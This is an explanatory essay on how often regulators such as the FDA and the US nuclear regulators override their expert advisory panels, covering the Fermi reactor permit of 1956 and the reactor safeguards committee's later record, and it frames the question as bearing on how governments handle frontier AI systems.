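# When Regulators Override Their Expert Advisory Committees in Safety Approvals

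## Advisory committees and what it means to override one

An advisory committee, or panel, is a standing group of outside experts that gives a regulator a formal opinion on a technical question, often by vote. Regulators of medicines, nuclear reactors, animal feed and air pollution consult such panels before they decide what to allow. Usually the panel only advises, and an official can make a final decision that goes against its vote or stated opinion. Such a decision is an override. How often regulators override their panels, and what follows when they do, is relevant to how governments handle frontier AI systems, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level yet built. If outside experts are to judge whether such a system is safe enough to train further or release, governments need to decide whether that judgement is binding or only advisory.

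Regulators give two reasons for consulting panels: expertise and legitimacy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, employs its own doctors and statisticians, but they cannot cover every disease, and a panel can bring in people who regularly treat the one under review. Panels also add legitimacy because the public can watch the panel debate the evidence, and patients and doctors can speak. The FDA gives both reasons on its page about its 50 committees and panels.

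An outside vote also makes a hard decision easier to defend, a reason officials seldom mention. In July 2026 a senior FDA official approved Tudriqev, a treatment for advanced melanoma that the agency had already rejected twice. BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again* reports that the agency's reviewers had agreed to reject it a third time and that the official overruled them. According to an internal memo, a 10–3 panel vote in the drug's favour weighed heavily in that choice. The memo is consistent with the panel having changed the official's mind, but also with its having given the official support for a decision already half made.

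### How a panel works

An FDA committee ordinarily has nine standing members, whom the agency picks for their expertise to serve terms of one to four years. Anyone may nominate themselves or someone else. *FDA Advisory Committees*, in the statisticians' magazine Chance, notes that most committees also include a consumer representative and a nonvoting industry representative. The agency can add temporary members for a single meeting when the standing members lack a specialty, so who votes on a given product depends partly on whom agency staff choose for that meeting.

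Agency staff also write the questions that the committee votes on. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends wording with few qualifiers and no leading phrases. Members should vote simultaneously, because people who vote in turn may follow the earlier votes. Each member's name and vote are then read into the public record. A chair who wants a vote on a question the agency did not pose should first clear it with the FDA officials at the meeting.

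The FDA announces a meeting at least 15 days ahead and, according to its consumer guidance, generally publishes the briefing papers no later than two business days before. That can leave outsiders only two business days to check the statistics of a clinical trial.

Legally, a committee's vote is only advice. The federal rule in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* leaves the FDA commissioner "sole discretion" over any matter that a committee considers, though the agency says it generally follows the recommendations. How much weight the vote deserves is disputed. The FDA tells prospective members that they contribute mainly through the discussion. Robert Califf, then its commissioner, went further in February 2023, saying that panels do not exist to produce "gladiator votes" and that full-time civil servants should decide whether to approve a drug, as quoted in the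 consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

Panel members disagree with him. In interviews for the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 87 percent of 30 current and former members gave voting the highest score for importance. People tend to value their own role, so this is weak evidence that votes improve decisions. A better argument for voting is that it leaves a definite record that anyone can compare with the agency's decision. Without a vote, a discussion can end with views so mixed that nobody can tell whether the agency followed the committee's advice.

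### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The rule that American panels advise and officials decide comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which Congress passed partly to limit the number of committees. In the current U.S. Code (2024), Congress declares that the function of advisory committees "should be advisory only". Under a later provision, only the President or a federal officer may determine what action to take on a matter before a committee, unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. Congress can give a panel more than advisory power, but it has to do so expressly, and the committee's charter must then specify the authority.

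Several provisions protect the members' judgement. Membership must be fairly balanced in points of view, and those who set up a committee must guard against improper influence by special interests or the appointing authority. Meetings are open to the public, committees keep detailed minutes, and an agency head who closes part of a meeting must give reasons in writing.

The committee's existence and meetings have much less protection. It can meet only when a federal officer calls the meeting or approves it in advance. For committees that advise agencies, that officer also approves the agenda. An officer must attend each meeting and can adjourn it if the officer finds that doing so is in the public interest. A committee lapses after two years unless the President or the responsible official renews it, or unless the Act of Congress that created it sets another term. A committee is therefore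 free to reach its own conclusions, but an agency that dislikes them has lawful ways to limit the committee's future advice.

The Act does not cover some committees, including those made up wholly of federal employees, those created by the National Academy of Sciences, and those that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve.

### Four degrees of power

A panel is weakest when its advice is secret. Only the regulator reads the opinion, so it can depart from that opinion without anyone outside knowing, and the panel can influence the decision only by persuading the regulator.

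With **public advice**, the regulator can still depart from the opinion, but legislators, journalists and courts can see it do so. FDA panels work this way. In 1957 Congress set up the same arrangement for the reactor safeguards committee, which advises on American nuclear power plants.

A stronger panel gives **advice that the regulator must answer**. By law, a regulator who departs from that advice has to give reasons in public, which others can then test. The 1972 Act contains a narrow version of this duty for committees that advise the President. Within a year of such a committee's public report, the President or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. The Act has no such rule for committees that advise agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* cites a survey of more than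 400 FDA panel members, 94 percent of whom wanted the agency to develop a process for explaining decisions that go against a panel's advice.

A **binding decision** has the most force, because it takes legal effect without the regulator's agreement. Some binding panels can block an approval but cannot compel one. An official who disagrees with a binding panel has to appeal, seek a change in the law or wait for new members, which makes appointments to these panels more important.

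### Permissive and restrictive overrides

An override can be permissive or restrictive. In a permissive override, the regulator allows what the panel advised against. Suppose a panel votes 8–3 that the maker of a gas heater has not shown that its safety valve works in freezing weather, and the regulator licenses the heater anyway. A restrictive override is one where the regulator refuses or limits what the panel would have allowed. An example would be banning a crop spray from open fields after a panel voted 10–1 that it was safe at the proposed dose.

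Under the definition, either the panel or the regulator can be the more cautious party, and either can be under commercial or political pressure. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) describes a July 2026 meeting at which an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) despite a lack of substantive evidence for their benefits and safety. An official who rejected that recommendation and insisted on better evidence would be making a restrictive override.

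### How the FDA approves a drug

Whether a decision contradicts a panel depends on the legal test the decision had to meet, and the FDA has more than one. Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States without the agency's approval, and the U.S. Code requires applicants to submit full reports of the studies on whether the drug is safe and effective. The standard for effectiveness is "substantial evidence", which ordinarily means well-controlled trials showing that patients benefit.

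Some trials instead track a surrogate endpoint, such as a protein level or the size of a tumour, which researchers use to predict a benefit that patients would feel. A validated surrogate can support regular approval (Rabbee, 2020, *Biomarker Analysis in Clinical Trials with R*). If the surrogate is less certain, the FDA may grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious or life-threatening disease, provided the drug affects a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" (U.S. Code, *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*). The agency may require the company to run a further trial of the real benefit, and can withdraw the approval by a faster procedure if that trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

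Karas, in *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval*, reports that accelerated approval is commonly described as a social compromise, in which patients get a promising drug sooner and the company promises proof later. *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* lists 328 of these approvals by the FDA's drug centre through the end of 2024.

Accelerated approval still requires substantial evidence, but the law lets the agency rely on weaker kinds of study for one step, linking the surrogate to the benefit. A panel can accept that a drug lowers a protein and still doubt that lowering it helps patients, and most disputes about accelerated approval are about that link.

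### Decisions that resemble an override

The FDA can approve a drug after a negative panel vote by deciding a different question from the one the panel answered. If a panel votes that a trial has not shown a benefit, it has not said whether a surrogate endpoint is reasonably likely to predict one, so the FDA can grant accelerated approval and say that it never contradicted the vote. The best-known case of this dispute is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the agency approved in 2021 against its panel's vote. The defence is logically sound, but the agency writes the questions and chooses the approval route. If it changes route after the meeting, the panel has had no chance to vote on the point that decided the approval. The agency can avoid this problem by asking directly, as it did with Tudriqev, where the panel voted 10–3 on whether the results were reasonably likely to predict a meaningful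 benefit.

Other cases are harder to classify. In 2026 a panel considered camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, and voted 6–3 that the main trial had not demonstrated a clinically meaningful benefit. The FDA approved the drug. According to BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s SERD pill overcomes adcomm defeat to win FDA nod*, panelists objected that the trial switched patients to the new drug earlier than doctors normally would, and thought the evidence too weak to set that precedent. The panel did not vote on whether to approve the drug, but there is little case for approving a drug without a meaningful benefit, so it seems fair to count this as a permissive override.

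An agency can avoid overriding a committee by not consulting one. Under FDA regulations, specific provisions send certain matters to a committee hearing, and the commissioner decides whether a hearing on any other matter would serve the public interest. For a medical product, the director of the review division usually makes the choice. The Federation of American Scientists found that 55 percent of the drugs the FDA approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with 6 percent in 2021. In 2025, Worst Pills, Best Pills criticised the agency for moving further away from meetings on individual drugs. Fewer overrides may therefore mean only that the agency consults its committees less often.

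If an official replaces a panel's members and the new ones endorse what the old ones would have opposed, the record shows that the panel and the official agreed. Outsiders can rarely prove that the official wanted a different answer, because terms expire anyway and someone has to fill the seats. Membership plausibly matters. *Capricor, Replimune illustrate why FDA must listen to rare disease specialists*, a BioSpace opinion piece by a doctor with a rare neurological disease, compares the Tudriqev panel, which included melanoma specialists, with one that met a day earlier on a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The Duchenne panel, which he says had no Duchenne specialists, voted 9–3 against the therapy. But the two products had different data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the members from the effect of the evidence.

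### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

Whether an override turns out well or badly doesn't settle whether it was a sound decision, because chance also affects the outcome. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a serious accident at a new plant at 30 percent, the regulator puts it at 10 percent, and the regulator licenses the plant. Having no accident would be 90 percent likely on the regulator's estimate and 70 percent likely on the panel's, so it would favour the regulator's estimate by only nine to seven. An accident would favour the panel's estimate by three to one, which is stronger evidence but still a single event. Neither result would show whether the plant was worth a risk of 10 or 30 percent, which depends on how much people needed it and what the alternatives were.

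The same caution applies to drugs. If the follow-up trial of an accelerated approval fails, patients took a drug that did not help them. The official's prediction may still have been reasonable at the time, because accelerated approval is meant for cases in which some predictions will fail. The results can also take years. The main data from Tudriqev's confirmatory trial are due in September 2030.

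Refusals are harder still to judge, because hardly anyone uses a refused product and its effects stay unknown unless another country allows it or the company pays for another trial. People do use approved products, so evidence accumulates, including evidence that the approval was a mistake. Any list of overrides that went wrong will therefore contain more permissive than restrictive ones, even if officials err equally often in both directions.

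## The Fermi reactor permit of 1956

In August 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) let a company start building an experimental nuclear reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Two months earlier the AEC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The dispute lasted five years and led Congress to establish the ACRS by law.

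The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and deciding which reactors were safe to license, two jobs that were hard to combine. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted private companies rather than the government to build the new plants. One of the first volunteers was the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a consortium led by Walker Cisler, the president of the Detroit Edison utility. PRDC applied for a construction permit in January 1956 and named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The fullest account of what followed is *Controlling the Atom* by Mazuzan and Walker (1984), who were staff historians at the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but criticise the AEC freely.

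### A new kind of reactor

PRDC wanted to build a fast breeder reactor. In any reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms and sustain the chain reaction. Most reactors use water to slow the neutrons. A fast breeder leaves them fast, and the spare ones turn a form of uranium that cannot fuel the reactor into plutonium, which can, so the plant makes at least as much fuel as it uses. Liquid sodium cools the reactor. It carries heat very well, but it can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

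The main worry was how the reactor would behave as it got hotter. A stable reactor has a negative temperature coefficient, meaning that heat slows the chain reaction, so a fault partly corrects itself. If the coefficient is positive, heat speeds the reaction up, and the power can rise faster than operators can control it.

The AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho, EBR-I, had shown a positive coefficient under some conditions. During a test of this behaviour on 29 November 1955, less than six weeks before PRDC applied, the operator misunderstood a signal and used a slow shutdown method instead of a fast one. Part of the core melted in an incident that lasted two seconds. Later analysis attributed the positive coefficient to fuel rods bending in the heat.

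### What the ACRS advised

The ACRS heard PRDC's case on 3 June 1956. Three days later its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent the AEC a letter that all the members had agreed on. They knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at the site, but they found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run there without public hazard. They also could not say whether experiments could supply the information before the planned startup in 1959 or 1960.

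In the letter, the members asked for a clear demonstration that the EBR-I instability could not occur in PRDC's design. They also wanted evidence that the steel containment building would hold if the core melted, and that falling pieces of core could not come together and restart the chain reaction. They urged the AEC to press ahead with a larger Idaho breeder, EBR-II, because it was the only planned source of operating experience with a comparable reactor. EBR-II would produce 15 megawatts of electricity, compared with 100 for PRDC's reactor, and the AEC did not expect to run it until 1959.

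The members disagreed about how likely the experiments were to reassure them. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, put his own confidence at about 95 percent and that of some colleagues as low as 50 percent. Some wanted a prototype at a remote site regardless of the experimental results. Brooks told AEC staff that he did not know whether the Commission should issue a construction permit. He thought the ACRS should take the most conservative position on the hazard, and the commissioners should decide what chance of an accident to accept, given how much the country needed the programme.

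### The fight over the letter

The ACRS letter was an internal document, and the public learned of it through a budget hearing. On 28 June Strauss told a House subcommittee that PRDC would break ground on 8 August and that he meant to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to issue the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who often clashed with Strauss, read the ACRS's conclusions into the record. He was arguing for more research money and wanted to show that the safety problems were real. He also went to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC. According to Anderson's memoirs, Murray feared that the AEC would ignore the warning and grant the permit.

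Anderson demanded the letter. The other commissioners replied that the letter was advice on a pending decision and that disclosing it would damage the independence of their staff and advisers. They sent it on 13 July but asked the Joint Committee to keep it "administratively confidential". Anderson refused to accept it on those terms. He argued that people living near reactors, and their state governments, had a right to know the hazards. When Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, asked for a copy, the AEC refused.

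The AEC's case for secrecy collapsed in October, when the commissioners learned that Harold Price, the official in charge of licensing, had given PRDC a copy of the panel's letter in mid-June. The company seeking the permit had been able to read the panel's criticism, while the governor of the state where it would build had not. The AEC published the letter two months after issuing the permit and told the Joint Committee that its request for confidentiality had been "a mistake".

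### The vote and the case for approving in stages

On 11 July PRDC amended its application and promised many of the experiments the ACRS wanted. Price's staff accepted that the safety questions were still open but thought that PRDC and the AEC could answer them in time. They recommended a permit on condition that PRDC resolve the questions before receiving an operating licence.

The commissioners met at the start of August. Mazuzan and Walker give the date as 1 August, but *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) gives 2 August. Murray asked McCullough whether the ACRS had changed its views since June. McCullough said it had not, and Murray announced that he would therefore vote against the permit. Strauss, Willard Libby and Harold Vance voted for it. The fifth commissioner, John von Neumann, was seriously ill. Murray asked that the press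 release mention the split vote, but the others refused.

Vance gave the fullest defence. He admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a construction permit until it was satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting might delay a very important programme, and he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good. He added that the AEC would not let the reactor run until it was satisfied that the public would be safe.

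This staged-approval argument has some merit. A construction permit does not itself expose anyone to radiation, because a half-built reactor has no fuel in it. Engineers also learn about a design as they build it, and research might answer the ACRS's questions. If the answers were bad, the AEC could refuse the operating licence and the company would lose its money.

The objection to allowing construction before settling the licence is that refusal becomes harder once the money has been spent. Senator Hubert Humphrey raised this in the 1954 debate on the Atomic Energy Act, warning of "considerable pressure" to approve the finished plant. That pressure might come from the agency as well as the company, because an agency looks bad if a project it has backed is never used. In 1957 the AEC added to its own stake by signing a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research and other help,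 while it was still holding hearings on whether the permit should stand.

A week after the vote, McCullough told his colleagues on the ACRS that the AEC had not gone against their advice and clearly intended to tie its fast-reactor research to PRDC's project. The ACRS had never told the AEC to refuse a construction permit. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the Supreme Court ruling that ended the litigation, Justice William Brennan described the committee's report as "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's probable safety.

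But the AEC's own regulation also required, for a construction permit, enough information to give "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of the general type proposed could operate at the site without undue risk. The ACRS had told the Commission that there was not enough information to give assurance about this reactor at this site. The panel's doubts were largely about fast breeders as a type, which weakens any defense that the regulation covered only the general type. It therefore seems fair to count the permit as a permissive override, though a milder one than approving a reactor after a plain vote against it.

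### The unions' challenge

On 31 August 1956 the United Automobile Workers and two other trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. The unions also had political reasons, since they favoured publicly owned power and 1956 was an election year. Walter Reuther, the auto workers' president, said the unions would support the reactor if it proved safe.

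The AEC granted the hearing but let construction continue. The hearing ran from January to August 1957 and put some of the country's leading reactor experts under public cross-examination for the first time. Hans Bethe, a physicist who advised PRDC, testified that engineers could detect an instability safely at low power, long before it became dangerous at high power. Manson Benedict of the ACRS agreed that such tests could work, but wanted the cause of the EBR-I instability identified before anyone tried them on PRDC's reactor. Four other ACRS members, including McCullough and Brooks, said they stood by the June 1956 letter, although research had advanced since then.

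The AEC confirmed the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959. In the second decision the commissioners found reasonable assurance of safety "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". The unions challenged that wording in court, arguing that the law required the same finding of safety before construction as before operation, and that the AEC had made a weaker one.

On 10 June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the unions challenging the permit. Judge Henry Edgerton wrote that the AEC had to find that the reactor could operate safely before allowing construction. He added that Congress could not have meant the AEC to allow a reactor near so many people without "compelling reasons". Judge Warren Burger, dissenting, thought the majority was taking over decisions that Congress had given to the AEC. The court ordered construction to stop, but PRDC obtained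 a stay and kept building.

A year later the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by seven votes to two. Brennan held that the 1954 Act set up two steps and that the AEC could leave its definitive safety finding until the second. Reactor technology was changing fast, he wrote, and problems that seemed impossible to overcome might be solved "in the very process of construction itself". Congress had known about the AEC's practice for years and had not changed it. The Act also contained no mention of compelling reasons.

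Brennan answered the objection about money by pointing out that the AEC had no legal authority to consider PRDC's investment when deciding on an operating licence, and that PRDC had accepted that it might lose everything. The AEC could not issue a licence without a public ACRS report and a public hearing, after which the unions could go back to court. The justices would not assume that the AEC would break the rules.

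Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought this unrealistic. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. He believed Congress had required the safety finding before construction for this reason, and he called the AEC's approach "light-hearted".

None of the judges decided whether the reactor was safe, and the majority and the dissent were partly answering different questions. Brennan said what officials may lawfully consider, while Douglas predicted how they would behave. A rule against weighing the investment cannot stop the investment from affecting how officials read doubtful evidence. Douglas's argument also has a weakness, because some evidence about a new design comes only from building and running a reactor. The more cautious ACRS members' answer was to build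 the first one somewhere remote.

### The accident of October 1966

The AEC later licensed the reactor to operate, and it started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a piece of zirconium lining came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Operators shut the reactor down, and there was no abnormal release of radioactivity outside the plant. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

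The ACRS had warned in 1956 about fuel melting, but not that a loose piece of metal in the coolant could cause it. The hazards Mazuzan and Walker report from its letter were an unstable response to heat, a containment failure after a meltdown, and melted fuel restarting the chain reaction.

Brooks had come closer in a separate letter that summer. He wrote that untested technology always produces surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can still seriously affect safety. The purpose of a prototype was to expose problems that engineers would not know to look for in experiments. He thought the lack of one was the only serious safety argument against licensing the reactor.

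The accident is good evidence for Brooks's general point but weaker evidence that the permit was a mistake. The ACRS had asked whether the reactor could run without hazard to the public, and the accident did the public no harm. That fits the AEC staff's view that the containment would cope, but one partial melting that left the containment intact is little evidence of what a worse one would have done. A prototype would have revealed the fault only if it had contained the same lining. The AEC decided to let the reactor run years after it issued the 1956 permit, and with more evidence, so any blame for the accident falls at least as much on the operating licence as on the construction permit.

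### The 1957 law

Congress acted without waiting for the courts. In August 1956 Anderson ordered a study of how the AEC licensed reactors, and the Joint Committee's staff published it in March 1957. The study covered whether to require public hearings, publish safety reports and separate the AEC's regulators from its promoters. Anderson put the first two ideas into a bill. The AEC opposed both, but it badly wanted the Price-Anderson bill, under which the government would cover part of the cost of a nuclear accident. General Electric had said it would stop work on a large reactor in Illinois without that cover. Anderson had his proposals added to the Price-Anderson bill, and the AEC accepted them to get the rest. President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on 2 September 1957.

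The Act made the ACRS a statutory body with up to 15 members serving four-year terms, so the AEC could no longer abolish it. The ACRS had to review every application for a power or test reactor. Its report had to go into the record of the application and be open to the public, except for classified material. The AEC had to hold a public hearing on each application. The Act did not require the commissioners to follow the ACRS's advice or to explain a decision to depart from it.

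Representative Chet Holifield, the only member of the Joint Committee to oppose the bill, proposed on the House floor that Congress go further and forbid the AEC to issue a licence after an adverse ACRS report. A favourable report would not have forced the AEC to approve a reactor. Holifield said the proposal would give the panel "some teeth". The House rejected it overwhelmingly.

Mazuzan and Walker report no arguments against the amendment, so the reasons for opposing it have to be inferred. The vote is weak evidence about the amendment's merits, because the House could barely keep enough members present for the debate and usually followed the Joint Committee on nuclear matters.

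The Joint Committee saw the 1956 affair mainly as a failure of openness. As Bowen and colleagues recount, its report on the bill argued that "full, free, and frank discussion in public" was the surest way to make reactors safe and keep people informed. If secrecy had allowed the AEC to dismiss the ACRS's doubts, publishing the ACRS's reports would solve the problem and leave the decision with the commissioners.

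The main argument against publication was that experts would be less frank. Most ACRS members had opposed regularly releasing their reports, and one insurance executive told the Joint Committee that public controversy might discourage people from serving. But according to the staff study, experts were unlikely to change the substance of their findings just because other people would read them.

A veto would also have worked against the bill's main purpose of building the nuclear industry, because investment would have been riskier if a panel of part-time experts could stop any reactor. Anderson expected openness, by contrast, to help the industry by giving the public and insurers more confidence in licensing.

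Making the ACRS's reports binding might also have changed how the panel behaved. Brooks wanted the panel to be as cautious as possible because somebody else would weigh the benefits. With binding reports, its members would have had to choose between blocking reactors they thought were probably worth the risk and softening their warnings to let them through.

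## The reactor safeguards committee from 1957 to 2026

The 1957 Act gave the ACRS a guaranteed place in reactor licensing but no power to stop a reactor, and Congress has never given it that power. The AEC at first read the law as requiring the committee to review every new application and every amendment to a permit or licence. In 1962 Congress limited the review of amendments to those the Commission thought worth referring, and it has not substantially changed the committee's duties since. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's licensing work, along with the ACRS. In 2025 the White House told the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum.

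### How a review works

When a company applies to build or run a reactor, NRC staff check the application against the regulations and write a draft safety evaluation. The ACRS then reviews the staff's work. Its members, experts in different aspects of reactor safety and plant operation, work part time and report directly to the commissioners.

Subcommittees question the staff and the company on particular topics, sometimes before the draft evaluation is complete. The full committee, which meets about ten times a year, then discusses the main safety issues and publishes a report, usually a letter. The members say whether they think the project is safe enough and what, if anything, the staff should do. The staff reply in writing, explaining what they will change or why they think no change is needed, and then issue a final evaluation. If the staff and the ACRS still disagree, the commissioners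 decide. They can issue the licence once the staff have finished a separate environmental review and any hearings are over.

An override would therefore usually mean the commissioners siding with their own staff against the ACRS. Such a decision is easy to spot because the exchange of letters puts both positions on the record before the commissioners choose. The staff's reply also resembles the regular explanations that FDA panel members have asked their own agency to give when it decides against advice.

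In an April 2026 study for Columbia University's energy policy centre, Bowen and colleagues argue that the committee adds to the staff's review because its members consider the plant as a whole, while staff specialists tend to check compliance one area at a time. Members should therefore be more likely to notice a hazard that involves several areas. The public can also watch much of the discussion. Over four recent fiscal years, 55 percent of ACRS meetings were fully open, and another 38 percent had an open part followed by a closed session on companies' proprietary information.

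### Influence without a veto

In 1959 the ACRS reviewed a plant at Piqua, Ohio, that would use an organic liquid instead of water as its coolant. The members wrote that they could not consider the project "without undue public hazard" unless it had a more substantial containment system. The applicant accepted the recommendation.

The AEC could legally have licensed Piqua with the weaker containment, but the ACRS's objection would have been on the public record, three years after the dispute over the Fermi permit. That may be partly why the applicant gave way. The advice was also easier to act on than the 1956 letter, because the ACRS was asking for a particular piece of equipment rather than information that nobody yet had.

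Other early reviews affected the whole industry. In 1964 the committee raised the possibility that a control rod could shoot out of the core at the Connecticut Yankee plant, and designers changed large water-cooled reactors to prevent it. Two years later the committee reported that nobody was paying enough attention to emergency planning. That report eventually led to regulations setting minimum requirements for emergency plans at nuclear power plants.

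The committee's review of NuScale Power's small modular reactor shows the same influence over a longer period. NuScale applied for design certification in December 2016. Between 2016 and 2020, the committee discussed the design at 40 full and subcommittee meetings and wrote 27 reports. The 2020 safety report concluded that the reactor could operate without undue risk to the public, but the members listed several issues that might still matter and asked to review them again.

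One risk was boron dilution. Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. If water with too little boron flows into the core after a shutdown, the reaction can start again. In 2022 NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version of its reactor, producing 77 megawatts of electricity instead of 50. The new design addressed boron dilution and the other risks, and the company supplied a summary of tests on certain valves. The ACRS then recommended approval.

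It is hard to know how much of that redesign was due to the ACRS. NuScale was already changing the reactor to get more power from it, and its engineers might have fixed the boron problem anyway. The committee got a second chance only because the company came back for another approval. If NuScale had built the 50-megawatt version, the members would have gotten the second look they requested only if the NRC had agreed to arrange it.

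The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan closed in May 2022. Its owner then decided to restart it, which nobody had done with a closed American nuclear plant. The main safety concern was cracking in the steam generator tubes, the thin metal tubes that separate the reactor's radioactive water from the water that drives the turbine. The ACRS discussed the cracking at a public meeting on 3 September 2025, and people from Michigan called in with their worries.

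The committee found the restart plan sound. But it noted that conditions specific to Palisades might have made the cracking more common, advised the staff on how to resolve the problem, and said it would monitor the restart and the first period of operation. Because the committee agreed with the company, the case does not show whether the NRC heeds the committee's objections. The review did give local people an answer from experts who worked for neither the company nor the NRC's staff.

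Bowen and colleagues' account of the committee's influence since 1957 includes no case in which the commissioners rejected the ACRS's view of a licence. The clearest recent difference they describe between the committee and the staff concerned Grand Gulf, a site on the Mississippi River where a company wanted an early site permit, which approves a location before anyone commits to building there. The ACRS thought the staff's evaluation should be more explicit about the danger of explosions from transport accidents on the river. The staff asked the company for more information and analysis and included the results in their final evaluation, so the commissioners had no disagreement to settle.

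### How much the NRC accepts

The ACRS reported that the NRC had fully implemented, or would fully implement, about 85 percent of the committee's recommendations from fiscal 2023, and had partly implemented, or would partly implement, the rest. By that count, the NRC rejected none outright.

This is strong evidence that the NRC takes the committee seriously, but weaker evidence that the committee makes reactors safer. The ACRS did the counting itself, and a minor request to clarify a document may count the same as a demand for new equipment. Members who know the staff well may also recommend what they think the staff would accept. On the other hand, the percentage leaves out problems that staff and companies fix during subcommittee meetings, before anyone writes a formal recommendation.

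The Grand Gulf recommendation was the only one the ACRS made in reviewing the six early site permits the NRC has issued since 2000. The committee's agreement with the staff on the other five could mean that the staff's work was good or that the committee's review added little. Site reviews are a fairly easy test, though, because the NRC has long experience judging earthquakes, floods and nearby hazards. The committee had more to say about new designs such as NuScale's.

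### What the reviews cost

Bowen and colleagues estimate that ACRS reviews took about 3 to 11 percent of the total licensing time for new reactors. They measured the time between the staff's draft safety evaluation and the ACRS's report, which is roughly how long the staff wait for the committee. In the table below, a combined licence allows a company to both build and operate a plant. In 2023 and 2024, Kairos Power received permits to build the test reactors Hermes and Hermes 2.

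| Type of approval | Total licensing time | Wait for the ACRS report | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permits (average of six) | 45 months | 2.4 months | 5.3% |
| Combined licences (average of eight) | 85 months | 2.5 months | 2.9% |
| Hermes construction permit | about 24 months | 3.1 months | 12.7% |
| Hermes 2 construction permit | about 14 months | 1.4 months | 9.8% |

The construction permits have the highest shares mainly because the NRC licensed those reactors much faster. If the NRC keeps speeding up and the ACRS does not, the committee will take up a growing share of the schedule. Under the White House's reforms, the NRC has 18 months to review a reactor design, and a wait of 2.5 months would be about 14 percent of that.

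The estimates also miss some of the burden. The ACRS held 22 subcommittee meetings on the South Texas plant's combined licence application, and such meetings take up staff and company time even when they do not delay the licence. Any further analysis the company then has to do adds time too. For Grand Gulf, the review and the staff's response to it took 16 to 24 percent of the licensing time. The committee probably did not cause all of Grand Gulf's delay, because the staff also needed one to five months to finish their evaluations of the other five sites, where the ACRS had recommended nothing.

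The cost in money is less certain, because the NRC does not publish it for individual reviews. Dividing the committee's budget by the number of reports it wrote gives between $183,000 and $245,000 a report, depending on the year. A report on a single technical method may need only two meetings, while a complete design can need dozens, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of any particular review. It also excludes the hours that companies and NRC staff spend preparing for the ACRS, which may cost at least as much as the committee, according to the study.

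Richard Meserve, who co-wrote the study, chaired the NRC under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. He knows how commissioners use the committee's advice, but he might be inclined to defend an institution he once led. He and his coauthors interviewed current and former ACRS members, who have an obvious interest in the committee's survival. The timings come from the NRC's published dates, so anyone can check them. Meserve and his coauthors' judgement that reviews are worth the cost depends more on their own views.

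### The case that reviews duplicate the staff's work

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, says ACRS reviews are "lengthy" and "often redundant" with the staff's own, and that they impose a high administrative burden for little gain in safety. It wants Congress to end them for combined licence applications that use a standard design the NRC has already approved.

*Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from the office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger, argues that an outside committee was essential in 1957, when nuclear power was largely untested and the government had few experts of its own. It adds that the NRC has since built up a great deal of technical knowledge, yet the ACRS still reviews nearly every application on top of the staff's work. Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the bill, which would change this.

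Her argument is strongest for repeat designs. If the ACRS has already examined a reactor, reviewing an identical one at a similar site is unlikely to teach it much. The NRC's regulations already require the committee to review only what is specific to each combined licence application, such as the site, and not to reconsider a common design. Bowen and colleagues also accept that some reviews of approved designs add little.

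The argument that ACRS review duplicates the staff's work is weaker for new kinds of reactor. Many companies now propose to cool their reactors with sodium, helium or molten salt, but the NRC has mostly regulated water-cooled plants. A second review of those designs repeats some of the staff's work, but that is how an independent check finds mistakes. Its value depends on how often the ACRS finds something important that the staff missed, which neither the critics nor the defenders have measured.

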